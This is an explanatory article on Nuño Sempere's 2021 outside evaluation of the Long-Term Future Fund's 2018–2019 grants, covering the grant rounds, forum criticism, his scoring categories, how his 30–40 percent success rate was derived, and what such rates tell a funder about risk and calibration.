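# Nuño Sempere's 2021 evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

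## Which grants were evaluated, and why did an outsider do it?

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* assessed the outcomes of 23 charitable grants, a little over two years after they were due to be paid. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had recommended the grants. It pooled donations to fund projects meant to improve the long-term future, especially by reducing risks from artificial intelligence and pandemics. Working mostly from what he could find online, Sempere estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the grants had succeeded. He published only two of the individual assessments.

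The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a donation platform that opened in February 2017 and was run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) when the grants were made. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors to EA Funds picked a broad cause, and the managers of the fund for that cause chose the grants. Three other funds covered global development, animal welfare and the effective altruism community itself. The LTFF lasted until 2026, when its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back.

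A longtermist grant is justified mainly by its expected effect on the far future. Nobody can observe that effect two years later, so an evaluator has to look at nearer-term results, such as whether a workshop took place or a paper appeared. Sempere also had in mind hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures, much as venture capital investors do. Because a funder who gives this way expects many failures, the grants have to be judged together.

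### The change of managers in 2018

The LTFF was a different kind of funder at first. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, also had a demanding job as a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with far more money to give. In July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer (2018) complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* that the LTFF had made only one grant since its launch, of about $14,000, while more than $1 million sat unspent. Gaensbauer also found that the fund told donors on its web page to expect support for newer organisations, whereas Beckstead had said he would mostly fund groups he already knew.

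Beckstead had given his reasons that April. He lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from projects of one or two people, and he thought poorly vetted projects could do more harm than wasting money, by representing important ideas badly or by lingering after they failed and keeping better projects from taking their place. He also told Gaensbauer, in a reply, that Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find a suitable one.

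Beckstead's last round followed within weeks. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists LTFF grants to only four organisations, all of them established. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, received $488,994. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, received $174,021. CEA itself received $162,537, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours received $91,450. When MIRI (2018) announced its share, it already called Beckstead the fund's "departing administrator".

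CEA then replaced Beckstead with a team of five. Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the team, whose other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* (2018), CEA said it preferred teams because they would have more time to find and vet grants, more capacity to publish explanations, and a wider set of personal networks, and because more people could learn grantmaking.

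Sempere describes the rounds that followed as the work of Habryka and colleagues. This is a fair description of the writing, since Habryka wrote most of the reasons published in April 2019, but he was not the chair. Fallshaw was chair until July 2019, when Wage succeeded him, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

### The two rounds

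The new team made five grants worth $95,500 in its first round, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the payout report (the public list of a round's grants, with the managers' reasons). The managers kept the application process very short so they could finish before the end-of-year giving season. More than 50 small projects applied, and the managers thought they would have liked to give such projects about $250,000 in total. They did not have time to evaluate many of the promising ones, so they left part of the roughly $120,000 available unspent.

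The April 2019 round was nearly ten times larger. Applications had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened the round for two more weeks. They received nearly 100 applications. According to a fund manager's later post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, managers and advisers scored applications from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. They then discussed every application that at least one of them favoured.

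They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records that the fund paid 21 of these, worth $875,150. Private donors paid for the other two. One was a $20,000 grant for work on burnout. It did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and after a revision CEA judged it to be outside the fund's historical scope. The other was a $28,000 plan to give away books, which a donor funded before CEA had decided.

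The selection below gives an idea of the range.

| Recipient | Round | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | April 2019 | $150,000 | Unrestricted |
| MIRI | Both | $40,000 and $50,000 | Alignment research; unrestricted in April |
| Ought, a nonprofit applying alignment ideas | Both | $10,000 and $50,000 | General support; unrestricted in April |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | April 2019 | $70,000 | Expanding the platform and its community |
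| Vyacheslav Matyuhin | April 2019 | $50,000 | A community hub in Moscow |
| Robert Miles | April 2019 | $39,000 | Videos on AI alignment |
| Alex Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | Doctoral research on AI safety |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April 2019 | $30,000 | Independent research on AI safety |
| AI Safety Camp | April 2019 | $25,000 | Training for aspiring researchers |
| AI summer school | November 2018 | $21,000 | A second year of teaching |
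| Orpheus Lummis | April 2019 | $10,000 | Self-study before a doctorate |

CFAR, MIRI and Ought together accounted for $300,000, or about 29 percent of the money recommended over the two rounds. Most of the rest was for individuals and small projects, and the median recommendation in April 2019 was $30,000.

The explanations grew longer too, though unevenly. Wage's were a few sentences each. Zhu backed three independent alignment researchers with $30,000 each, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them, and left MIRI's researchers to assess the quality of their work. Habryka wrote at length and included his doubts. He thought Turner's research was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment, but recommended the grant because he admired how Turner had approached learning the field and because researchers he trusted were more hopeful. He worried about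 the departure of CFAR's founding staff, but recommended giving CFAR the largest grant of the round because he thought there was a good chance it would otherwise have to lay off many employees. A later evaluator can compare results with explanations like these, which Beckstead had hardly provided in his rounds. Sempere still found some of the reasoning opaque, and suspected that the managers sometimes knew things they had chosen not to publish.

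Sempere's evaluation does not cover every grant in the date range given in its title. He left out Beckstead's rounds and the August and November rounds of 2019. In August, the fund made 13 grants worth $415,697, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). For November, Habryka published shorter reasons in *Long-Term Future Fund* because the managers had run out of time. Sempere wanted grantees to have had at least two years to produce a result that an outsider could find and recognise, and the August 2019 grants were slightly less than two years old in June 2021.

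### What commenters objected to in 2019

The April 2019 grants drew more than 200 comments on the EA Forum. Many were warm, and several commenters praised the detail and openness of the explanations. One found the explanations more transparent than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its reasoning. Other comments were hostile, and two years later Sempere recalled that some grants had been "scathingly criticised".

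The $28,000 grant for books attracted the most argument. The applicant wanted to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of about 2,000 pages meant to teach scientific thinking, to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. That comes to about $43 for each set of four hardbacks. One critic wrote that the recommendation lacked the evidence effective altruists normally ask for, and that cheaper books about effective altruism itself would work better if the aim was recruitment. Another thought the grant could harm the movement's reputation. Habryka argued that olympiads select for very able young people who have made few commitments, so a book that improves their thinking could matter a great deal. He conceded that he did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him.

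A second complaint was about grants to individuals with no concrete project. One commenter who went through the whole discussion counted two such grants, together worth $40,000, that seemed to rest on a manager's personal confidence in the recipient. Habryka had himself expressed hesitation about some grants of this type. For one researcher, he had deliberately written the recommendation so that the recipient could change direction if the planned collaboration did not work out. That flexibility is sensible for a promising person, but it leaves an evaluator without a fixed goal to judge the grant against.

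Critics of the $70,000 grant to Metaculus asked why a charitable fund was giving money to a company instead of buying a stake in it, and whether the round's several forecasting grants duplicated one another. Another participant answered that the other forecasting projects were not companies, and that the legal groundwork for investing would not be worthwhile if it were used for perhaps one case a year. Habryka's own reservation was that nobody worked on Metaculus full time. He had recommended less than half of the $150,000 requested.

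The same commenter calculated that these objections applied to four grants worth a total of $138,000, or 15 percent of the money recommended. The commenter was impressed with the round overall and estimated that individual donors and large foundations would have missed 20 of the 23 grants.

A more general worry was that the fund favoured people already in its managers' networks. Habryka said that the managers had turned down some plans that seemed good because they had no time to assess applicants they did not know. Several commenters thought a fund giving out nearly $1 million should make time for this. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, but he agreed that the fund needed more capacity to vet applicants.

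Some of the criticism was mere scorn. One commenter's list of supposed absurdities included $39,000 for "unsuccessful youtube videos". That grant went to Robert Miles, and Sempere later rated it more successful than expected.

A commenter asked whether the managers had a plan for following up, and what success would look like for each grant. A fund manager answered that they would like to do follow-ups but were short of time, and suggested that a half-time employee could help. For the time being, he expected to look closely at past grants when the same people applied again, which he thought many would do. He also expected to evaluate the grants better when a new funding decision depended on it. But this approach covers only people who reapply. People whose projects failed or who left the field have less reason to do so, so it would probably miss failed grants most often. A few grantees reported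 on their own initiative. For example, the organisers of a biosecurity summit posted a retrospective of their event.

### Sempere, Gooen and the conflicts of interest

Sempere was surprised that, two years on, neither the LTFF nor any large donor to it had published a review of this kind. Ozzie Gooen, with whom he worked on forecasting research, suggested that he write one. Gooen is at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group that works on forecasting and estimation. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Nuño Sempere*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten calls Sempere a researcher at the same institute and credits him with Metaforecast, a website for searching predictions.

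Gooen and Sempere had been looking into whether projects in effective altruism could have more evaluations. LTFF grantees were a convenient test because they had passed a fairly high bar and were a clearly defined group. The two also wanted to see how much one person could learn from public information with little outside help. A commenter who wrote as a participant in the project said that it was meant as a foundation for later work, and that they were going slowly because such evaluations can be controversial or harmful. The project was not meant to help donors choose between EA Funds.

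Sempere was an outsider in that he had no part in the 2018–2019 decisions and had never seen the applications, but he had ties to the fund. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant of $41,337 to him for a year of independent research, part of it with Gooen. Matt Wage, who wrote up that grant, was one of the five people whose earlier choices Sempere was about to assess. Gooen had closer ties, since he had received money in both of the rounds under review: $20,000 in November 2018 to start an online forecasting community, and $70,000 in April 2019 to build forecasting software. These ties don't show that the ratings were lenient, but both men had reasons to stay on good terms with the fund, and readers cannot check for leniency because most of the ratings are unpublished.

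As a precaution, Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 in total because of what he called a perceived conflict of interest. He did not name them, but he says he did not evaluate grants where people had told him things privately without expecting a later evaluation. The five and the 23 he rated make 28, the number of recommendations in the two rounds, so he seems to have counted the two that private donors paid for. However, his figures total $998,650, which is $20,000 less than the two rounds' total of $1,018,650, and he does not explain the difference.

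## How were the grants scored, and what were the results?

Sempere aimed for roughly 80 percent of the value of a full evaluation in 20 percent of the time. For each grantee, he briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI) and tried to draw a conclusion from what he found. He consulted few other people because involving them would have taken much more time.

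Sempere did not have the applications, so he had to compare his findings with the short descriptions and reasons in the payout reports. These varied in how clearly they showed an evaluator what to look for. For AI Safety Camp, EA Funds published an excerpt in which the organisers said they planned to send participants questionnaires and keep track of the blog posts and articles that the teams produced. The unrestricted grants to MIRI and CFAR offered no such guidance. Even where Habryka described how he hoped a grantee would use the money, he added that he did not mean it as a restriction.

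### What counted as a success

Sempere's main categories compare a grant with what was "expected". A commenter asked whether this meant the fund's expectations, his own, or those one might have of longtermist donations in general. Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the managers' rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He would ideally have measured value per dollar in a common unit, but he thought this was impractical for grants of different sizes in different fields.

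The ratings are therefore little help in comparing how much good different grants did. A two-day workshop that went ahead as planned could get the same rating as a research project that produced an important theory. Sempere said that leaving out total value was probably one of the parts of the post he liked less. The labels also mix two scales, since a grant can do as well as expected and still fail if the managers thought failure was likely. His answer to the commenter suggests that he would have counted such a grant as a failure, but he did not say so.

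The results were as follows, with percentages calculated from his counts and dollar amounts.

| Category | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
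| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

### Where the 30 to 40 percent might come from

Sempere summarized this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, but he did not show how he calculated it, and the most obvious calculations give different results.

| Way of counting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only "more successful than expected", out of all 23 grants | 26% |
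| Top two categories, as a share of the money | 41% |
| Top two categories, out of all 23 grants | 48% |
| Top two categories, out of the 17 grants with known outcomes | 65% |
| Top two categories plus all six unknown grants, out of 23 | 74% |

The differences come mostly from the six grants he found very little about. The 48 percent figure counts all six as failures, and the 74 percent figure counts them all as successes. The 65 percent figure leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that they succeeded about as often as the others. The uncertainty is larger when grants are weighted by size, because these six were bigger than average. The share of money that went to successful grants could be anywhere from 41 to 76 percent.

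Other calculations fall within Sempere's range. If only "more successful than expected" counts, the success rate among grants with known outcomes is 6 out of 17, or 35 percent. Adding back the five grants he excluded for conflicts of interest gives 11 out of 28, or 39 percent. By dollar amount, that share is $325,750 out of $998,650, or 33 percent, though this total is the one that falls $20,000 short of the payout reports. However, Sempere said he left the five grants out of his percentages, so this second match may be a coincidence. He may have chosen a round range somewhere between 26 and 48 percent. If "as successful as expected" counts as a success, his headline figure is lower than his table supports.

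One commenter had a more basic complaint, that readers could not see what Sempere had classified as a failure and so could not tell what any success rate meant. Sempere published only two of his assessments, withholding the rest to protect the grantees. Those two do not show what he counted as a failure, because both grants got good ratings, but they do show what kind of evidence he was using.

### Robert Miles's videos

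When Habryka recommended the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, the videos on Miles's own YouTube channel were getting about 20,000 views each. Sempere found that the nine videos Miles had made in the two years since averaged 107,000 views. He put the cost at 7 cents per view, "assuming a grant a year", and called this very cheap.

The figure of 7 cents per view is slightly off. Nine videos with 107,000 views each have 963,000 views in total, so one grant of $39,000 works out at about 4 cents per view, and two such grants, one for each year, at about 8 cents. The difference is too small to matter for the rating.

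Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon, and probably some advertising income, so Sempere argued that the fund should not get all the credit for the views. He said that its Shapley value, or share of the credit, was somewhat lower than one might think.

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together. It takes every order in which the contributors could have joined, works out how much each one adds on joining, and averages the results. For two contributors, A and B, the formula is

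A's share = ½ × (value with A alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with B alone).

*Shapley values* (2019) explains why Sempere preferred the formula above to the more common counterfactual measure, which credits each person with everything that would not have happened without them. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. The project needs both donations, so the counterfactual measure credits each donor with 15 units, for a total of 30, twice what the project produced. The formula credits each of them with 7.5.

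The counterfactual measure can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have invented it without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half.

To illustrate how this affects the Miles grant, suppose, with invented numbers, he would have made three videos with only his Patreon supporters, seven with only the fund, and nine with both. The fund's share would then be ½ × 7 + ½ × (9 − 3), or 6.5 of the nine videos. That would raise the cost per view from 4 cents to 6 for one grant, and from 8 cents to 11 for two.

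Sempere's own adjustment was much larger. He wrote that something like 30 cents per view would still be pretty cheap, again without showing a calculation. He may have been thinking of another example in the 2019 essay, in which saving a life requires four parties and each gets a quarter of the credit. Each party's cost per life is then four times as high, and the same adjustment would raise 7 cents per view to 28.

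Sempere did not compare the price per view with that of any other video project, and he had no estimate of how much the audience would have grown without the grant. More importantly, Habryka had recommended Miles to interest future researchers, not simply to reach as many people as possible. Sempere acknowledged that the deciding factor was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and that this was still uncertain. He nonetheless rated the grant "more successful than expected". That seems a fair description of the channel's growth, but the grant's intended effect remained unmeasured.

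### The Moscow hub

Vyacheslav Matyuhin's $50,000 grant was harder to assess. It supported Kocherga, a Moscow venue for rationalists, people who try to improve their reasoning, often as part of the community around the website LessWrong. Visitors paid by the minute, with tea, biscuits and events included.

Almost everything Sempere knew about the Kocherga grant came from Matyuhin. Sempere relied on a retrospective Matyuhin had written before the grant, Matyuhin's LessWrong profile, his reply to a message from Sempere, and a Russian-language website. Sempere said the grant was difficult for a non-Russian to evaluate. According to Matyuhin, the money had kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which it became financially independent. By 2021 it was holding 8 to 12 online events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations, as well as some paid training.

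Matyuhin's retrospective, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018), makes part of this account easier to believe. It lists monthly expenses of about $8,700 against revenue of $6,000 to $9,000, and Matyuhin reported that he had been covering most of the losses from his savings. EA Funds nevertheless described the venue as financially self-sustaining. A grant of $50,000 would have covered losses of $1,000 to $3,000 a month for well over a year.

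The retrospective also suggests that Kocherga had not grown much. In 2018 it was already hosting 40 to 50 events a month, about the same rate as in 2021. Besides keeping Kocherga running, Matyuhin's team had said in its application that it wanted to add two people, improve its workshops, and develop a model for building communities in other cities around the world. Habryka also hoped that the grant would help talented people and ideas move from Russia to the English-speaking groups working on the long-term future. Sempere's published assessment covers none of these aims. He concluded that the case for Kocherga's impact was similar to what it had been three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful as expected".

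That was generous judged against the application, which asked for money for an offline hub that would grow. It is more reasonable if one allows for the pandemic and counts online events as "something similarly valuable".

The rating also describes only the situation in June 2021. Some years later, a LessWrong user asked whether Kocherga was still active, and Matyukhin (as he spells his name there) said it was not. He wrote that the venue had closed during the pandemic and the project had continued online for about two years. He left Russia after the war in Ukraine began, and the project had been "mostly dead" since then.

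### What silence implies

Kocherga's closure illustrates why failures are hard to find online. Matyuhin published a long, detailed report when he was raising money, but the only account of the closure that turns up alongside it is a short reply to a stranger's question. If this is typical, an evaluator who finds nothing about a grant should lower their estimate of how well it went.

Sempere made this argument in a separate EA Forum discussion, where he had asked how much of an evaluation like his should be public. He divided projects into four groups: legibly good, silently good, legibly bad and silently bad. An evaluator who searches and finds nothing can rule out the two legible groups, so the odds that the project was good depend on the ratio of silently good projects to silently bad ones. He expected this ratio to be worse than the overall ratio of good to bad, because he thought that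 most projects fail silently, while someone writes a post about a large portion of the successes.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works for 100 projects.

| | Public information | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Bad | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Before searching, the evaluator should give a project a 50 percent chance of being good. After finding nothing, that chance falls to 15 out of 55, or 27 percent. If the same 27 percent chance applied to the six unknown grants in Sempere's table, one or two of them would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would be about 55 percent.

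The result depends heavily on how often good projects leave public information. Sempere pointed out that independent research on foundational questions might be much less legible than a conference. If 30 of the 50 good projects left no public information, instead of 15, the chance that a project was good after an empty search would be 43 percent, not much lower than before the search. He also worried that judging people this way might push them into work that is easier to see.

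Aaron Gertler had argued in the same discussion that when a quick search finds nothing, the responsible conclusion is that it is unclear what happened. Someone who received a grant to write a book and never published one may have failed, but may also have become seriously ill. When Sempere objected, Gertler explained that he meant what to write about an individual project, not what to believe privately. He agreed that silence is a bad sign when one expected a visible result, and he was willing to draw conclusions about a whole round. If he could find no results from seven out of ten grants, he would think less of the fund's average grant, without calling any one of the seven a failure. He would be blunter about a very large grant to an organisation whose website had since disappeared.

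Sempere's table also treats "very little information" as a separate category, not a kind of failure. He was at first inclined to treat silent projects as unsuccessful, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find, or difficult for an outsider to recognise. He did not say how many grants he followed up on or how many ratings changed as a result, so it is hard to know how much silence should count against the remaining six. It probably should count somewhat, which would put the true success rate nearer to 48 percent than to 74.

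### Which kinds of grant did better

The pattern Sempere stated most firmly was that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to have done significantly better. He didn't report a statistical test, so "significantly" here means "by a lot". The commenter who took part in the project and had read the full review had the same impression. This commenter thought that people who had previously produced something valuable had gone on to produce more than people who merely seemed prestigious.

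Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people first do something for free, show they can do it, and later get paid for it. He noted that the model has tradeoffs but did not list them. An obvious one is that it excludes people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

When a commenter asked about types of grant, Sempere replied that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations. Most individuals doing research had visibly done well. Conferences and workshops had generally delivered, he guessed because their plans were more concrete. He couldn't generalise about grants for learning new skills because there was only one. He thought that checking whether similar grants had succeeded in the past might predict new results fairly well.

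These impressions are reasonable, but they come from 17 grants with known outcomes, split into several overlapping groups. In a group of five, changing one rating moves the success rate by 20 percentage points.

The patterns are also hard to separate from each other. The two payout reports include five events: a summer school, an unconference (a meeting whose participants set the agenda), a biosecurity summit, a careers workshop and AI Safety Camp. EA Funds was paying for the second year of the summer school, and the camp's organisers had already run two camps. If those two went well, it could be because they were events or because their organisers had experience. Success is easier to establish for an event, since simply holding a workshop achieves much of what its organisers proposed, whereas a year of hard work on research may produce nothing useful.

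The search method may also explain part of the apparent advantage of experience. People with a track record are more likely to have a website or a readership, which makes their later work easier for Sempere to find.

Sempere himself raised a similar doubt about research grants. The researchers who had not visibly done well seemed to him to have had less well-defined plans, but some people with vague plans had also succeeded. Since he already knew the results when he read the plans, he thought he might be rating a research direction as less well defined because it had failed.

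## What does a success rate of 30 to 40 percent tell a funder?

Sempere wrote that part of him found the rate disappointing, but that it might mean the fund had taken the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter on the EA Forum thought instead that the results looked too positive for the fund to be taking enough risk. Another thought the main lesson was that the managers seemed to have a good idea of how well their grants would do, since about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short.

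### Was the fund taking the right amount of risk?

To judge from a success rate whether a funder takes the right amount of risk, we need to know what rate that amount of risk would produce. Nobody in the discussion proposed one, and it depends on how much the successes are worth. A funder comes out ahead with a success rate of 3 percent if each success is worth 50 times its cost, but needs a rate above 50 percent if each is worth only twice its cost.

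Sempere's ratings also leave out much of the risk, because they mostly cover a grant's near-term purpose, not its effect on the far future. If half of all grants achieved their near-term purpose and one in 50 of those went on to matter in the long run, only one grant in 100 would matter in the long run. The fund would then be taking very large risks despite a success rate of 50 percent.

So a high success rate does not show that the fund was too cautious, and a low one could result from bad planning or from managers choosing the wrong people rather than from suitable boldness. The commenter who had wanted more risk later took a similar view, saying that the share of grants beating expectations had no straightforward implication for the question.

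### Were the managers well calibrated?

The commenter who saw good calibration excluded the six grants with very little information. Of the other 17, six did better than expected, five did as well as expected and six did worse, so the three groups are nearly equal in size.

The tie depends on excluding those six grants. If five of them did badly and one did as expected, 11 grants fell short and six did better. The commenter also counted every grant in the two lowest categories as a surprise, though some may not have been. In the April 2019 payout report from EA Funds, Habryka wrote that of the grants he recommended, he felt least confident about $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis's self-study. Sempere's rating of that grant is unpublished, but a poor result would have been little evidence that Habryka was miscalibrated.

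I think the larger problem is that a well-calibrated funder of long shots should not expect a tie at all.

Suppose a fund makes ten grants, each with a 10 percent chance of producing 100 units of value and otherwise producing nothing, for an expected value of 10 each. On average, one will produce 100 and nine will produce nothing, so even with perfect forecasts, nine grants fall short of their expected value for every one that exceeds it. An even split between grants that did better and worse than expected is a sign of good calibration only if the managers were forecasting the typical result, and Sempere's categories don't show whether they were forecasting that or the average.

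A proper test needs forecasts with probabilities, written in advance. The LTFF managers' scores from −5 to +5 were not forecasts of this kind. Open Philanthropy asks its staff for forecasts with probabilities. For example, a grant investigator might give a 70 percent chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 as true or false. Of those, 382 (51 percent) came true.

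Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. They were fairly well calibrated, except that events they had called at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though that group contained just eight scored predictions.

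The score was only modestly better than chance because the forecasts had little resolution, meaning that staff rarely gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Subtracting that from 0.25 gives 0.213, and poor calibration added only about 0.004 to the score. So even if the LTFF's managers were well calibrated, they may not have been very good at telling the best projects from the rest.

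The 51 percent is close to the 48 percent of grants in Sempere's top two categories, but the two figures measure different things. Open Philanthropy's figure counts predictions, and a typical grant had several. Some were about outcomes that worried staff, and an event given a 20 percent chance should usually not happen. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, often after talking to the grantee, whereas Sempere was an outsider relying mainly on web searches. Open Philanthropy's grants were also much larger. Its staff made about one prediction for every $1 million granted, and the LTFF recommended less than $1 million in the whole April 2019 round.

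### How can fewer successes be worth more?

Much of the forum discussion was about heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few cases account for most of the total value. Here is an invented example with two portfolios of ten equal-sized grants each.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grants | 8 | 3 |
| Value of each success | 2 units | 2, 2 and 60 units |
| Total value | 16 units | 64 units |

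Portfolio B has the lower success rate but is worth four times as much as A. Its managers may have been lucky, since without the largest success B would have been worth a quarter as much as A. If that success had a probability of p and the other results were certain, B's expected value was 4 + 60p, which is more than A's 16 only if p is above 20 percent.

A low success rate is not good news in itself. Sempere found it strange to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed, and he tried to work out when that would make sense. He imagined a bag containing "golden tickets", which are extremely valuable, "sure things", which reliably do a little good, and "duds", which do none. Failures are encouraging if a sure thing is worth much less than the average value of a random draw from the golden tickets and duds. In that case, a dud suggests that the fund is picking from the more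 valuable mix of golden tickets and duds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a fund is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious fund's grants all succeed and are worth 1 unit each. A bold fund's grants succeed one time in 20 and are then worth 100, for an average of 5. The observer learns whether a grant succeeded but not how much it was worth. If the grant fails, the fund must be bold, so the expected value of its next grant rises from 3 to 5. If it succeeds, the fund is about 95 percent likely to be cautious, and the expected value falls to about 1.2.

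Sempere doubted that real projects were like this, because golden tickets must pay off completely or not at all. He thought the impact of GovAI, an AI governance research group, would more likely come in many sizes, with a long tail of larger effects. Repeated failures would make him less hopeful about GovAI, while some successes would raise his estimates of both its average impact and how widely its impact varied.

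Another commenter asked how a single success could be evidence about variation. Sempere replied that beating Magnus Carlsen at chess is evidence for two possibilities. The winner might be another top-ten player, or might be a lower-ranked, less reliable player who plays extremely well on good days.

The commenter who had wanted more risk gave another reason why a good success rate could be a bad sign. If managers favour projects that look typical or safe, they may exclude the best ones without noticing. Their grants would do better than the median application but could do worse than grants chosen by lottery.

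Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, of which 59 are worth 1 unit each, 40 are worth 10 each, and one, which is very odd, is worth 2,000. Managers who can recognise solid projects but always reject odd ones could make 20 grants worth 10 units each. Every grant would be ten times as valuable as the median application. But the average application is worth about 25 units, so 20 grants chosen at random would do better on average. An evaluator comparing results would probably not discover this, because four out of five random selections would miss the odd application, and those would average less than 5 units per grant.

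The commenter did not believe that the LTFF was doing worse than a lottery, at least if the lottery included the applications that managers rejected immediately, but argued that disappointing results from the best grants have several possible explanations. Suppose a funder expects the best fifth of its grants to produce 80 percent of the value, and they produce 50 percent. Value may be less concentrated than the funder thought, the managers may be missing the outliers, or the managers may have been unlucky. If luck is the problem, it could help to spend less time on borderline grants and more on attracting good applications, so that the fund makes more attempts.

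A funder cannot use Sempere's table to choose between these explanations. The same commenter pointed out that the table is compatible with a single grant having produced 99 percent of the value. That grant could be in the "not as successful as hoped for" category if the managers had hoped for more, though the commenter guessed that the most valuable grants were among those that had beaten expectations. Someone else suggested adding a category for grants that did extremely well, and thought that all that mattered was whether any grant belonged in it. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories, to account for total value.

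The suggested candidate for the new category was Roam Research, which makes a note-taking app, but neither of its grants was in the rounds Sempere evaluated. According to EA Funds, the LTFF gave Roam $10,000 in August 2019 on the recommendation of Alex Zhu, who had at first doubted that it would ever have active users. The LTFF gave it another $20,000 that November. Habryka (2019) reported that many researchers had started using the app and seemed to have benefited a lot, but said Roam should now look for money elsewhere.

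### What happened with ACX Grants?

ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's small-grants programme, gives some idea of how concentrated the value can be. It spent about $3 million over two rounds, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, on projects ranging from deworming drugs to land taxes. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 entries, mostly grantees' own reports with comments by Alexander.

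Alexander estimated that startups from the programme were worth about $50 million, though he could find only three worth more than $1 million. An early investor's typical 5 percent stake would have been worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to startups, so if the charitable projects had done equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. He treated this as a sanity check and not a real estimate, partly because much of the startup value came from one outlier. On the charitable side, he thought that one Australian lobbying group's achievements repaid a substantial part of the entire programme's cost.

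Like Sempere, Alexander found that people with a conventional record did well. They usually did better than small, scrappy startups. But one of his biggest successes was such a startup, the prediction market site Manifold, which got $20,000. A funder who responded to the general pattern by supporting only people with credentials would have missed it.

Alexander did not calculate a success rate, and some of the entries show why it would be difficult. One grantee tried to get Seattle to adopt approval voting. The proposal failed, but the city council's rival reform passed, and Alexander wondered whether to call this a success. Another grant supported a journal that published about two dozen articles of varying quality and then closed, which he said was about his median expectation. That outcome might fall under "as successful as expected" on Sempere's scale.

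Any rate calculated from these reports would also differ from Sempere's because of how Alexander collected them. He asked the grantees, who have reasons to describe their work favourably, and he suspected that lobbyists might be better than scientists at sounding successful. At least 17 of the 73 entries record no reply in the latest survey, although he could often find out something about those projects himself. The second round had had only about a year to produce results.

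### Would the rate apply to later grants?

With only 23 grants, chance could have changed Sempere's success rate substantially. If these were a random sample of the grants such a fund might make, and only the 11 in the top two categories were successes, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 29 to 67 percent.

Even the rounds that immediately followed may have been different. Habryka guessed that the August 2019 round was about 25 percent less cost-effective than the one in April. Sempere's categories could miss such a decline, because if managers expect less from a round, weaker grants can still do "as well as expected".

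Before Sempere published, commenters told him that the fund had changed too much for his results to carry over easily. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) announced a new team, chaired by Asya Bergal, and 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. The fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. With that much more money, it might have to accept weaker applications or it might attract better ones, and a funder can't tell which from the old success rate.

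The two-year horizon also limits what a funder can learn from the success rate. Ought and Metaculus have public records that continue well beyond it, but Sempere published no rating for either, and either could be among the five grants he excluded.

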